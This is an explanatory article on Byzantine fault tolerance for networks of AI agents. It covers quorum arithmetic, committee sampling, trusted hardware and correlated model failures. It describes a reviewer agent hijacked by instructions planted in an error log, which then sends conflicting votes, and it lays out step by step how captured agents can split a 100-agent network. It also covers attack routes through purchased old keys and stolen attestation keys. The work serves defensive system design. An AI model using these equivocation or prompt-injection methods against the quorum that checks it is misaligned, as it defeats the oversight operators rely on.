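# Byzantine fault tolerance in networks of AI agents: quorum capture, reputation and forks

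## What Byzantine fault tolerance promises, and where agents vote

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on one decision even when some of them send false or contradictory messages. The theory dates from around 1980, and aircraft control systems and many blockchains now rely on it. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to networks of AI agents, which are AI systems, usually language models with tools and memory, that send each other messages and vote.

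*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a cloud agent that misdiagnoses a database connection problem and proposes a firewall rule that would open the database to the whole internet. Suppose the company requires a majority vote of three reviewing agents, A, B and C, for such a change, and each reviewer applies the result to the servers it manages. An attacker has taken over C by planting instructions in an error log that C reads. A votes to approve and B votes to reject, while C tells A that it approves and tells B that it rejects. Both A and B correctly count the votes they have, but A finds a majority in favour and B finds a majority against, so A opens the database on its servers and B keeps it closed on its own.

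C is equivocating, which means sending conflicting votes or messages to different agents. C is a Byzantine agent, one that may do anything, including lie, stay silent or collude, whether by design, error or compromise. A and B are honest, which means only that they follow the protocol. With three members and unsigned messages, A and B cannot solve the problem by telling each other what C told them.

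### The generals

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) posed the problem for processors that exchange clock times or sensor readings. According to Lamport's note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a faulty one. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army. Lamport changed the generals from Albanian to Byzantine after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

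A commander sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

A commander and two lieutenants communicate through unsigned messages. The first lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him, "the commander told me to retreat." The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. Because both cases look the same to him, he must also attack if the commander sent different orders. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey an order to retreat, whatever the first one reports. A traitorous commander can therefore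 split the army by sending "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to the other.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, which have led people to believe false results. Pease and colleagues prove rigorously in their 1980 paper that three processors cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor, even if they can exchange messages forever.

With four generals, the loyal ones can agree despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each then follows the majority of the three reports he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to two lieutenants and "retreat" to the third, the lieutenants relay these orders faithfully, so all three have the same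 reports and attack. In general, without signatures, the total number of generals must be more than three times the number of traitors.

The problem arises because a liar can misreport what somebody else said. Digital signatures prevent this. A signature is a mark on a message that only its sender can produce and that anyone can check. If a traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the lieutenants can show each other the signed orders, see that the commander is the traitor, and follow the same agreed rule, such as to retreat. If messages are signed and arrive on time, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

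### Three promises, and the matter of time

The generals' first condition, called agreement, is that no two honest agents accept conflicting decisions. A second property, validity, requires that the decision meet a stated standard, such as being correct or permitted. In their early work, Lamport and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals into a bad plan, but they did not define a bad plan. They settled for a majority vote, reasoning that a few traitors can change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case nobody could call either plan bad. This reasoning fails for the firewall rule, because opening the database is a mistake even when the honest reviewers are evenly divided.

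Liveness, the property that the network eventually reaches a decision, depends on how long messages take. In a synchronous network every message arrives within a known time, so an agent that has heard nothing by the deadline can conclude that the sender is at fault. An asynchronous network has no such limit, and no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in one if even a single member may crash. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined an intermediate model, in which either a limit on delay exists but nobody knows it, or a known limit holds only from some unknown moment onwards. They require a protocol in this model to preserve agreement and validity however late messages arrive, but to guarantee a decision only once the delays settle down.

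Agents that call language models over the internet fit this middle case best. A review may take seconds, or much longer when a provider is overloaded, and other members cannot tell from silence alone whether an agent is slow, broken or hostile. Signatures also lose most of their advantage in this case. Dwork and colleagues proved that signatures do not raise the number of Byzantine members a protocol can tolerate on a partially synchronous network.

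### One round of Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced the protocol that made the theory usable. Castro and Liskov built a file system on it that ran only 3% slower than the unreplicated version. The protocol's members, called replicas, are copies of one service. They start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order, which the protocol sets.

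The order in which agents execute requests can matter a good deal. Suppose four agents, A to D, manage access rights, and at most one of them is Byzantine. Two signed requests are waiting. One grants a deployment account the right to change the production servers, and the other revokes it. The account ends up with access only if the agents execute the revocation before the grant. A is the leader, and a round goes as follows.

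1. Pre-prepare. A assigns the grant request the number 41 and sends the others a signed message with that number and a digest, a short fingerprint of the request. Each recipient checks the signatures and the fingerprint. It refuses the message if it has already accepted a different request as number 41 from this leader.
2. Prepare. Each agent that accepts tells all the others. The request counts as prepared at an agent once that agent holds the leader's message and two matching prepare messages from agents other than the leader, its own included. Three of the four agents now stand behind the same request, and no rival can also become number 41 under this leader, because an honest agent would have to back both.
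3. Commit. An agent at which the request is prepared announces this to all. Once it holds three matching commit messages, its own included, it executes the request, after any with lower numbers, and replies to the client that made the request. The client accepts a result when two agents return the same one, since at least one of the two must be honest.

The quorum here is three, so a decision needs three matching votes to count. Three signed commit messages for the same request form a certificate that anyone can check.

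The commit phase is useful only when a leader fails. After the prepare phase, an agent knows that it has the evidence for request 41, but not whether any other agent has it. If A dropped out at that moment, a new leader might give number 41 to the revocation. Three commit messages mean that at least two honest agents hold the evidence. A change of leader needs messages from three of the four agents, so at least one of those two takes part and supplies the evidence.

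Now suppose the attacker controls A. It sends B the grant as number 41, sends C the revocation as number 41, and sends D nothing. Neither request collects two matching prepare messages, so neither goes ahead, and the timers that B and C started on receiving the requests run out. Both stop accepting A's proposals and broadcast a call for a new leader, with proof of whatever they have prepared. D joins as soon as it sees two such calls. B, which is next in a fixed rotation, takes over once it holds valid calls from two other agents. It then proposes again, under its original number, every request that any of the three can prove was prepared. The others check B's work by repeating the calculation. A single hostile agent cannot depose a good leader, because a change needs calls from at least two agents. The waiting time doubles after each failed change, so a slow but honest leader eventually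 gets enough time.

The protocol guarantees agreement at any network speed, and liveness once delays are reasonable. It guarantees little about validity. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file, and every honest replica will then store the same garbage. Their remedy is access control, which limits who may write.

### What the agents are voting on

Classical replicas run the same deterministic program, so any honest replica can recompute a correct result. Lamport and colleagues stated that majority voting makes a system reliable only if all nonfaulty processors produce the same output from the same input. Even small clock differences can break this assumption. In Castro and Liskov's file system, each replica would have read a slightly different "last modified" time from its own clock, so the leader proposes a time and the others apply a fixed rule to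 it.

Two language-model agents may read the same incident report and propose different repairs, and *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) observes that both repairs may be safe. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) calls it impractical to force identical internal states on such agents. How much of the classical guarantee still holds depends on what the agents vote on.

Byzantine fault tolerance applies most easily when agents vote to approve an action. The proposal is a fixed text with a fixed digest, and each vote is yes or no, so votes can be compared exactly. Agreement, liveness and certificates carry over unchanged. Validity carries over only where every agent can run the same fixed check, such as whether the proposer has the necessary permission. Such a check can't establish whether the action is wise. In another scenario from *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026),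 an agent short of disk space mistakes a directory named "active" for backups still in progress and decides to delete it, although it holds the only live restore points. The command is well formed and authorised, so a classical protocol would execute it on every node. He and Yu call it an epistemic fault when an agent follows the protocol correctly but endorses a harmful change.

A panel's judgement can still be useful. In tests on 500 invented infrastructure changes, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* cut the share of unsafe changes approved from 18.5% with a single reviewing agent to 0.3%. The design combined different model families, weighted votes and vetoes for specialist reviewers, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The result is also an error rate measured on one set of scenarios, which is a weaker guarantee than the proof that a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol reaches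 agreement.

The theory fits less well when agents vote to choose an answer. Three honest agents may give the same correct answer in three wordings, and a protocol that compares digests would count three different votes. The usual validity condition, as Dwork and colleagues formulate it, is that if all members start with the same value, the group must decide on that value. With free text, this condition almost never applies. A network can avoid the problem by reducing answers to a short list of options, or by having one agent propose an answer and the rest vote on it. The second method restores agreement by turning the choice into an approval, but it lets the proposer decide which answer the others vote on. Neither method establishes whether the answer is true.

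When agents vote on a member's conduct, the strength of the evidence depends on the charge. Equivocation can be proved, because two conflicting messages with the same signature show any honest agent that the sender is faulty, as with the traitorous commander. Most other charges cannot be proved this way. An agent that keeps losing votes may be broken, or it may be the only one that is right, and an agent that keeps missing deadlines may be under attack. Castro and Liskov criticised two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, because an attacker could slow down honest members until the group took them for faulty and excluded them. Agreement still holds in such a vote, since all honest agents record the same verdict. But a wrong verdict does more harm here than in other votes, because each honest member expelled brings the hostile ones closer to control of later votes.

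### An early proposal for AI safety

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, proposed to carry the whole approach over to AI. Their starting point is that the usual safeguards try to make one model trustworthy, and that each of these can fail: users find ways round refusals, formal verification does not scale to large models, and a model may only pretend to share its developers' aims. They would instead run several models side by side and act only on what a quorum supports. To survive one bad module they call for four, isolated from each other, preferably with different designs, training data and vendors, and joined by a protocol such as Castro and Liskov's. Their examples cover all three kinds of vote. Modules in a car approve or refuse a manoeuvre, several instances of a chatbot compare answers before the user sees one, and a supervisor isolates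 or restarts a module that others keep outvoting. They cite the Space Shuttle as a precedent, where four computers ran in step and could vote out one that disagreed.

In their paper, deVadoss and Artzt argue by analogy, without an experiment, prototype or data. The analogy is weakest at their central claim, that the modules are certain to settle on the right outcome whenever more than half of them work properly. A bare majority is smaller than the quorum they themselves require. Sound models may also disagree on a judgement call, whereas correct replicas of a program all give the same answer. In their car example, four modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This counts as a success only because the example stipulates that the fifth module is wrong. If it were right, the same vote would send the car into a pedestrian.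 They later concede that modules with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision", and they recommend the method as a complement to work on the models' goals.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), a later pilot, did run language models, on ten mathematics questions and ten safety questions. GPT-4o-mini was the normal agent and the older GPT-3.5-turbo was the Byzantine one. Twenty questions is a very small sample, and a weaker model is a milder test than an attacker who tailors each lie to its recipient.

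### Block, split, dictate

All the guarantees described so far hold only while the number of Byzantine agents stays within the fault budget, the most a protocol can tolerate. Quorum capture occurs when Byzantine agents exceed that budget and control enough votes to block decisions, split the network or dictate results.

An attacker with enough votes to block can withhold them so that no proposal reaches a quorum. Honest agents still never contradict each other, but the network loses liveness, and even an urgent security patch waits indefinitely. To split the network, the attacker equivocates on a larger scale than reviewer C did. The captured agents sign both the grant and the revocation as number 41, so some honest agents complete a certificate for one and the rest complete a certificate for the other. This breaks agreement and forks the network into two with conflicting records. Dictating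 takes the most votes because the captured agents must fill a quorum by themselves. They can then certify the open firewall even if every honest reviewer votes against it.

In all of these cases, captured agents sign with their own valid keys, so a certificate for the open firewall passes the same checks as one from honest reviewers.

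## Choosing how many agents must agree

The network's designer sets N, the number of agents with a vote, and q, the quorum. These determine the fault budget f and how many agents an attacker must capture.

### The quorum rules

In the access-rights example, N was four and q was three. Two groups of three have six places, and only four agents can fill them, so at least two agents are in both groups. In general, any two quorums of q agents in a network of N share at least 2q − N agents.

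If the network produces one certificate for the grant as number 41 and another for the revocation as number 41, every agent in the overlap signed both. An honest agent never does that under one leader. All f Byzantine agents might sit in the overlap, so agreement requires at least one more agent there than f:

2q − N ≥ f + 1

Liveness limits the quorum from above. The Byzantine agents may never vote, so the honest agents must be able to fill a quorum by themselves:

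q ≤ N − f

Putting the largest permitted quorum, N − f, into the first rule gives 2(N − f) − N ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to N ≥ 3f + 1. A network needs four agents to tolerate one Byzantine agent, seven to tolerate two, and a hundred to tolerate 33.

Castro and Liskov reach the same number by considering how many replies an agent can safely wait for. It can wait for only N − f, because the other f may never come. But the silent agents may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies it has are from Byzantine agents. The remaining N − 2f replies are honest and must outnumber those f, so N must exceed 3f.

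Malkhi and Reiter devised a more general version of the rules, based on which agents might fail together instead of how many. As *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) restates it, the designer lists every set of agents that might be faulty at the same time. For each set, any two quorums must share at least one agent outside it, and at least one quorum must contain no agents from it. This version suits a network in which all the agents on one provider's model may fail together.

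At N = 3f + 1, the only quorum that satisfies both rules is 2f + 1. Many descriptions give that as the formula, but it is unsafe for other values of N. Suppose the owner of the four-agent network adds two agents and leaves the quorum at three. Two groups of three may now have no member in common, so three honest agents can certify an approval while the other three certify a rejection. The safe quorum is the smallest whole number that is at least (N + f + 1)/2, which here is four. Even with the two extra agents, the network still can't tolerate two Byzantine agents, which would require seven agents in total.

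Many failures in an agent network are plain outages. An agent whose provider is down sends no messages, true or false, so the network needs fewer members to tolerate it than to tolerate a hijacked agent. *A PoW-less Bitcoin with Certified Byzantine Consensus* (2022) shows that tolerating b Byzantine and c crashed members takes 3b + 2c + 1 members in all and a quorum of 2b + c + 1. Surviving one hijacked agent while two others are offline therefore takes eight agents and a quorum of five. Treating all three as Byzantine would take ten agents and a quorum of seven. However, if two agents are hijacked instead of one, they can split the network of eight.

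### What an attacker needs

The same rules determine how many agents an attacker must control. Blocking decisions takes N − q + 1 agents, which leaves the honest agents one vote short of a quorum. Splitting the network takes 2q − N, enough to fill the smallest possible overlap between two quorums. Dictating decisions takes q, a full quorum. The numbers for a network of 100 agents are as follows.

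| Quorum | Agents needed to block | Agents needed to split | Agents needed to dictate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2 | 51 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 | 67 |
| 80 | 21 | 60 | 80 |

Suppose the quorum is 67 and the attacker holds 34 agents, one of which is currently the leader. That leaves 66 honest agents.

1. The leader sends the grant as number 41 to 33 of the honest agents, and the revocation as number 41 to the other 33.
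2. The attacker delays all messages between the two honest groups.
3. In each voting phase, the 34 captured agents vote for the grant in their messages to the first group, and for the revocation in their messages to the second.
4. The first group counts 33 + 34 = 67 votes for the grant and executes it. The second counts 33 + 34 = 67 votes for the revocation and executes that.

With 33 captured agents, the attack fails by one vote, because the two certificates would each need 34 honest votes, 68 in all, and there are only 67 honest agents.

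A quorum of 51 makes the attack far easier. If an attacker captures two agents and divides the 98 honest ones into two groups of 49, the captured agents can vote with both groups and bring each to 51. The claim that taking over a majority system requires 51% of the votes applies only to an attacker who wants to dictate its decisions.

The attack depends on the delay in step 2, because honest agents that exchanged the leader's two signed messages would see the fraud. The delay only has to last until both groups have acted. An attacker might cause it by flooding one data centre with traffic. If all the agents communicate through one relay, controlling that relay is enough.

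Raising the quorum protects agreement but weakens liveness, according to lecture notes from Stanford, and the right balance depends on the attacker's aims. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) considers members that would attack agreement but want the network to keep running, such as a thief who profits from conflicting payments. If most of the Byzantine agents are of this type, a quorum of 80 out of 100 is attractive, because a split then takes 60 agents. A saboteur who only wants to stop the network needs just 21 silent agents at that quorum, and only one at a quorum of 100.

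### Timing, signatures and trusted hardware

All these figures assume that messages may be late by an unknown amount and that a Byzantine agent can sign anything. A network needs fewer agents if either possibility can be ruled out.

*Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) lowers the requirement to N = 2f + 1 by assuming signatures and a known limit on delays. With five agents, two of them Byzantine, the quorum is three. Two quorums may share only one agent, and that agent may be Byzantine, so the overlap gives no protection. The protocol relies instead on the delay limit, which ensures that all the honest agents learn of a decision in time. Any later quorum includes at least one honest agent that knows of the decision and will not contradict it.

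Even with signed, timely messages, at least f + 1 honest agents are necessary when a server takes no part in the discussion and only receives a certificate. The server needs at least one honest signature on the certificate, so the quorum must be at least f + 1, and the honest agents must be able to fill it without help. Loyal generals can use such messages to agree despite any number of traitors because they only need to agree among themselves.

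Such protocols are hard to get right. *Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family* (2023) describes an attack that Momose and Cruz found on an early version of Sync HotStuff, a synchronous protocol with N = 2f + 1. By controlling the faulty members and the message delays, an attacker could break both agreement and liveness. Even a correct protocol of this kind, with 100 agents and a quorum of 51, tolerates 49 Byzantine agents only while every message arrives on time. If messages arrive late, two may be enough to cause a split. Castro and Liskov observe that delaying an honest member is generally easier than taking it over. Agents that wait on a busy model provider may be delayed without any attacker.

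Signatures alone do not help when delays are unknown. In the split described above, the captured agents' conflicting signatures prove their guilt only to somebody who holds both, and by the time anyone does, the two groups have already acted.

Trusted hardware prevents equivocation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter its code. *Fides* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to run a counter that attaches a unique number to every outgoing message. Once a captured agent has sent the grant as message 41, it cannot produce a second message 41 with the revocation. Conflicting certificates are then impossible as long as any two quorums share at least one agent, honest or not. The first quorum rule becomes 2q − N ≥ 1, and together with q ≤ N − f it gives N ≥ 2f + 1. A network of 100 agents can therefore tolerate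 49 Byzantine ones with a quorum of 51 and, unlike the synchronous protocol, needs no limit on delays.

Smaller quorums created a new problem in *Fides*. Each member's proposal refers to proposals from the previous round, and the hardware allowed Xie and colleagues to cut the number of references from 2f + 1 to f + 1. Two sets of references might then share only one honest member, and an attacker who could keep delaying that member's messages would halt the network. *Fides* prevents this with a new four-round rule for committing decisions.

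Giving the hardware to only some of the agents may not let the network tolerate any more Byzantine agents. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Fault Lines* that if m of N members have it, the number of Byzantine members must stay below the larger of N/3 and m/2. A network of 100 with 60 equipped agents can still tolerate only 33 Byzantine agents, because an attacker can carry out the split with agents that lack the hardware. The limit doesn't rise to 34 until 69 agents are equipped. With 80 it reaches 39, and 41 votes from equipped agents then form a valid quorum. This agrees with an earlier proof in *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* (2019) that no protocol can improve on 3f + 1 unless at least 2f + 1 members have a component that cannot behave arbitrarily.

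The assumption that nobody can break the hardware is a strong one. Xie and colleagues leave most known attacks on it out of their threat model because, they say, other measures can counter them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Machines use these keys to prove to others that a program is running inside the protected area. With one of them, an attacker could pass off an ordinary program as a trusted counter and equivocate again. In a network of 100 with a quorum of 51, two such agents could cause a split. In its announcement on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps to its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope.

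The attack requires physical access to the machine. Trusted hardware is therefore a reasonable basis for a smaller quorum when all the agents run in data centres that the network's owner trusts, but a poor one when strangers can join with their own computers. Trusted hardware does not improve validity in either case, because a captured agent can still cast a single, consistent vote to open the firewall.

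### Small committees from a large pool

In a pool of 10,000 agents, a full vote needs at least 6,667 matching votes, so if a language model must review the proposal for each vote, every decision takes at least 6,667 reviews. A common solution is to let a small, randomly drawn committee decide. *Secret Quorums* (Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi, 2024) explains that no small committee is safe with certainty, because in the worst case an attacker with a few agents in the pool has all of them on the committee. The argument for safety must therefore be probabilistic, based on how likely a random draw is to contain more Byzantine members than the committee tolerates.

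Suppose a quarter of the pool is Byzantine and the committee has ten seats, which gives it a fault budget of three. If the pool is much larger than the committee, each seat has a one-in-four chance of going to a Byzantine agent, whoever holds the others. The probability of exactly k Byzantine members is C(10, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k seats out of ten. For k from zero to three this gives 5.6%, 18.8%, 28.2% and 25.0%, or 77.6% together. The remaining 22.4% is the chance of four or more. The same sum for larger committees gives:

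| Seats | Byzantine members tolerated | Chance of exceeding that number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 22% |
| 50 | 16 | 9.8% |
| 100 | 33 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 66 | 0.44% |

The risk falls as the committee grows because the share of Byzantine members stays closer to the pool's 25%. It falls slowly at first because 25% is not far below the one-third limit. Reducing the Byzantine share of the pool is often more effective than enlarging the committee. If 10% of the pool is Byzantine, a ten-seat committee exceeds the one-third limit only 1.3% of the time, less often than a committee of 100 drawn from the original pool.

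If a committee has more Byzantine members than it can tolerate, the attacker can block or split it, but can't necessarily dictate its decisions. With ten seats and a quorum of seven, dictating takes at least seven Byzantine members, which happens in about 0.35% of draws from the pool that is a quarter Byzantine.

These chances are for a single draw, so a network that draws a new 200-seat committee for each of 1,000 decisions should expect about four bad committees. Algorand, a blockchain that relies on random committees, uses much larger ones for this reason. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (Wang, 2020) reports that Algorand's designers recommended about 1,500 members for each step of the protocol. At that size, with a quarter of the pool Byzantine, the chance of exceeding the budget is below one in a trillion.

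*Towards a General Theory of Consensus* (Fan, 2025) also uses probabilities, but applies them to the members' behaviour. Its "reliability quorum" is the smallest number of votes that reaches a target chance of success, given an estimate of how often each member fails. This suits accidental faults better than attacks, because an attacker decides when the captured agents misbehave, whereas it cannot influence a fair random draw.

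### Attackers who wait for the draw

The committee figures apply to a static attacker, who chooses which agents to corrupt before the draw. An adaptive attacker waits until the members are known before choosing which agents to corrupt, so the random draw no longer protects the committee. This attacker needs only 34 of the 10,000 agents, or 0.34% of the pool, to exceed the fault budget of a 100-seat committee.

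Secret selection is the usual defence. In Algorand's version, as Wang describes it, each member signs a public random value together with the round and step numbers, then converts the signature into a number between zero and one. If that number is below a set threshold, the member gets a seat. Only the member can compute the signature, so nobody else knows the result in advance, but anyone can check it afterwards. Each member can make only one valid signature on a given value, so it cannot keep trying until it gets a seat. With 10,000 agents and a threshold of 0.01, about 100 get a seat, though the number varies between draws.

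A committee member's vote includes proof that it was selected, so voting reveals that it is a member. Algorand therefore changes the committee at every step, so by the time an attacker learns who the members are, they have already voted. Members also sign with single-use keys and destroy each key after use, so an attacker who captures a member later cannot make it sign a second, conflicting vote.

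Perion and colleagues consider a faster attacker, one who sees a vote as it leaves, takes over its sender at once and stops the vote before it reaches any honest member. Repeating this a few times prevents a small committee from reaching a decision. Their remedy uses ring signatures, which prove that somebody in a group signed a message without revealing who. The attacker then does no better than by corrupting agents at random. The scheme also needs the network to mix the messages of many votes together, since traffic patterns could otherwise reveal who the members are. It also hides dishonest voters, which makes them harder to punish.

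None of this prevents members from cooperating with the attacker. Wang objects that a selected member can announce its seat to attract a bribe, and that nothing rewards it for destroying its old keys when it could sell them. Old keys are especially dangerous in a network that has grown. If a network began with 100 agents and now has 400, the founders are a quarter of today's members, which is within the fault budget. But they were once the whole network, so an attacker who buys their old keys can certify a false history from that time onwards.

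An attacker can also reach agents through the untrusted text they read. If every committee member must read the same error log, the attacker can plant instructions in it without knowing who was drawn, so keeping the committee secret or rotating its members does not prevent the attack.

### Signs of a wrong setting

If a network stalls whenever a few agents are offline, the margin between the number of agents (N) and the quorum (q) is too small. For example, seven agents with a quorum of five can't decide anything once three are silent. A network can also stall when every agent is working. If 60 of 100 honest agents approve a change and 40 reject it, neither side reaches a quorum of 67. If the network takes no action without a certificate, such a split is harmless unless the proposed action is urgent.

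When a network stalls, adding reliable agents and recomputing the quorum is safer than simply lowering the quorum. Lowering it from 67 to 51 out of 100 would probably end the stall, but would also cut the number of agents needed for a split from 34 to two. If operators instead add 20 reliable agents and keep the fault budget at 33, the quorum becomes 77, and the network can decide with 43 agents absent, up from 33.

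Conflicting certificates are more serious. Two valid certificates for opposite decisions, with the same number and the same leader, show that the Byzantine agents exceeded the budget or that the quorum was too small. The signatures help distinguish these cases. Every agent that signed both certificates is Byzantine, and with a quorum of 67 out of 100, at least 34 agents must have signed both. If no agent signed both, the quorum was at most half the network, and there may have been no cheating. In either case, the two groups hold different records, which they have to repair before they can vote safely again.

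The third fault is advertising a simple majority rule as Byzantine fault tolerance, which a reader can spot in the documentation before anything goes wrong. Majority quorums are standard in protocols such as Paxos, which databases use to survive crashes. A lecture at the University of Utah runs Paxos on three machines, one of them Byzantine, and one machine decides "xyz" while another decides "abc". A majority rule can be sound if messages arrive by a known deadline, if trusted hardware prevents equivocation, or if one trusted coordinator counts all the votes, although the coordinator then becomes the obvious target. A system that relies on a majority should specify which of these it assumes. Without any of them, a two-out-of-three vote cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent, because two majorities may have only one agent in common, as with C in the firewall example.

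## Estimating how many agents can fail together

A network of 100 agents can tolerate 33 Byzantine ones, but how many fail at once depends on what the agents have in common. If 60 of them run on the same model, a single instruction hidden in an error log that fools one will probably fool most of the others, pushing the number of failures past 33.

A common-mode failure occurs when several agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, prompt, data source or tool. It can happen without an attacker. Suppose the three reviewers of the firewall rule all approve it after consulting the same outdated network diagram, which shows the database on an isolated test network. Each reviewer follows the protocol, so none is Byzantine and the certificate is genuine, but the database is now open to the internet.

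### Budgets for honest mistakes

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu extend the quorum rules to cover this case. They keep f for Byzantine agents and add two budgets for honest ones, e and u. The budget e is the largest number that will endorse the same invalid decision. The budget u is the largest number whose votes are unusable when the decision is valid, because the agents reject it, abstain, miss the deadline or return something the network can't match with other votes.

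Both e and u come with a stated risk, whereas f is a worst-case assumption. If e is three at a risk of 5%, the chance that more than three honest agents endorse an invalid proposal is at most 5%.

The quorum then has to meet three conditions. For validity, an invalid proposal must always fall short of a quorum. It can collect f votes from Byzantine agents and e from mistaken honest ones, so

q > f + e

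The rule for agreement, which concerns the overlap between two quorums, is unchanged:

2q − N > f

It does not include e, because a mistaken honest agent signs only one vote and so cannot help to certify two conflicting decisions.

For liveness, the network must be able to approve a valid proposal while f agents stay silent and u honest votes are unusable:

q ≤ N − f − u

In a network of ten agents with f = 1, e = 3 and u = 2, validity requires at least five votes, agreement requires at least six, and liveness allows at most seven. The quorum can therefore be six or seven. A quorum of seven tolerates more mistakes, since it would still be safe if five honest agents erred together, but a quorum of six is less likely to stall, since it would still work with three unusable votes.

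If e rises to six, validity requires at least eight votes but liveness still allows at most seven, so no quorum size works. An eleventh agent would raise the liveness limit to eight, but this solves the problem only if the new agent does not share the weakness that makes the six fail together. If it is a copy of one of them, e rises to seven and validity requires nine votes.

A simpler and more cautious approach is to count every mistaken agent as Byzantine. With the original figures, this requires 3(f + e) + 1 = 13 agents, whereas eight agents with a quorum of five would satisfy the three separate conditions. Eight agents are enough only if mistaken agents never equivocate. If an injected instruction can also make an agent sign conflicting votes, that agent belongs in f. This depends on whether a language model or fixed code controls the signing.

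### What a count of votes cannot prove

He and Yu prove that no rule for counting votes can guarantee validity without some further assumption. Such a rule uses only the visible record of who voted, how they voted and whether their signatures are genuine. If it ever approves anything, it must accept some record, such as nine signed approvals to delete the directory named "active" from the earlier example. The same record could arise if the directory holds only unfinished backups and deleting it is harmless, or if it holds the only live restore points and all nine agents have misread the name. The rule would approve the deletion in both cases, and the second can't be ruled out without a limit on how often the agents err together.

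The proof shows that confidence in votes has to rest on something other than the count, not that votes are worthless. He and Yu list four possibilities: a fixed check that settles whether a proposal is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest agents will endorse the same mistake. Where a fixed check exists, it is the strongest of these. For example, a program that refuses every firewall rule open to the whole internet will block such a rule even if all the agents endorse it.

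### Why more copies do not help

Suppose nine agents each err independently on 10% of proposals, and a trusted coordinator takes the majority vote. The majority is wrong only when at least five agents err on the same proposal. The chance of exactly k errors is C(9, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(9 − k). Summing this for k from five to nine gives about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of a single agent's error rate.

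Now suppose each agent still errs on 10% of proposals, but on 2% of proposals all nine err together because of a flaw in their shared model. On the remaining 98% they err independently, at a rate of about 8.2%. The majority is then wrong about 2.03% of the time, 23 times as often as before. Almost all of these errors come from the shared flaw, so neither using 99 copies of the model nor requiring a unanimous vote would bring the rate below 2%. He and Yu prove more generally that if a group large enough to fill a quorum fails together with a certain probability, the risk of an invalid certificate is at least that high.

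Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each errs on 10% of proposals in both cases. Comparing them in pairs reveals some of it, because the correlation between two agents' errors is 0.18 in the second case. This correlation is zero if the errors are independent and one if the two agents always fail together.

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu used such pairwise correlations to choose reviewers. In a later paper, they warn that pairwise correlations do not determine how often a whole quorum fails. Suppose three agents each err on half of all tasks, and no two agents' errors are correlated. All three might err together on a quarter of the tasks, or on none of them. Both cases have the same pairwise correlations, so a designer has to count how many agents fail on each task.

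### How often separate systems fail together

Research on correlated failures predates language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working from the same specification and without contact with one another, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict.

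*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs calculated the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several coding tools.

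Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, and any two sound programs can outvote it. Voting did not remove the mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its theoretical benefit voting delivers in practice. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

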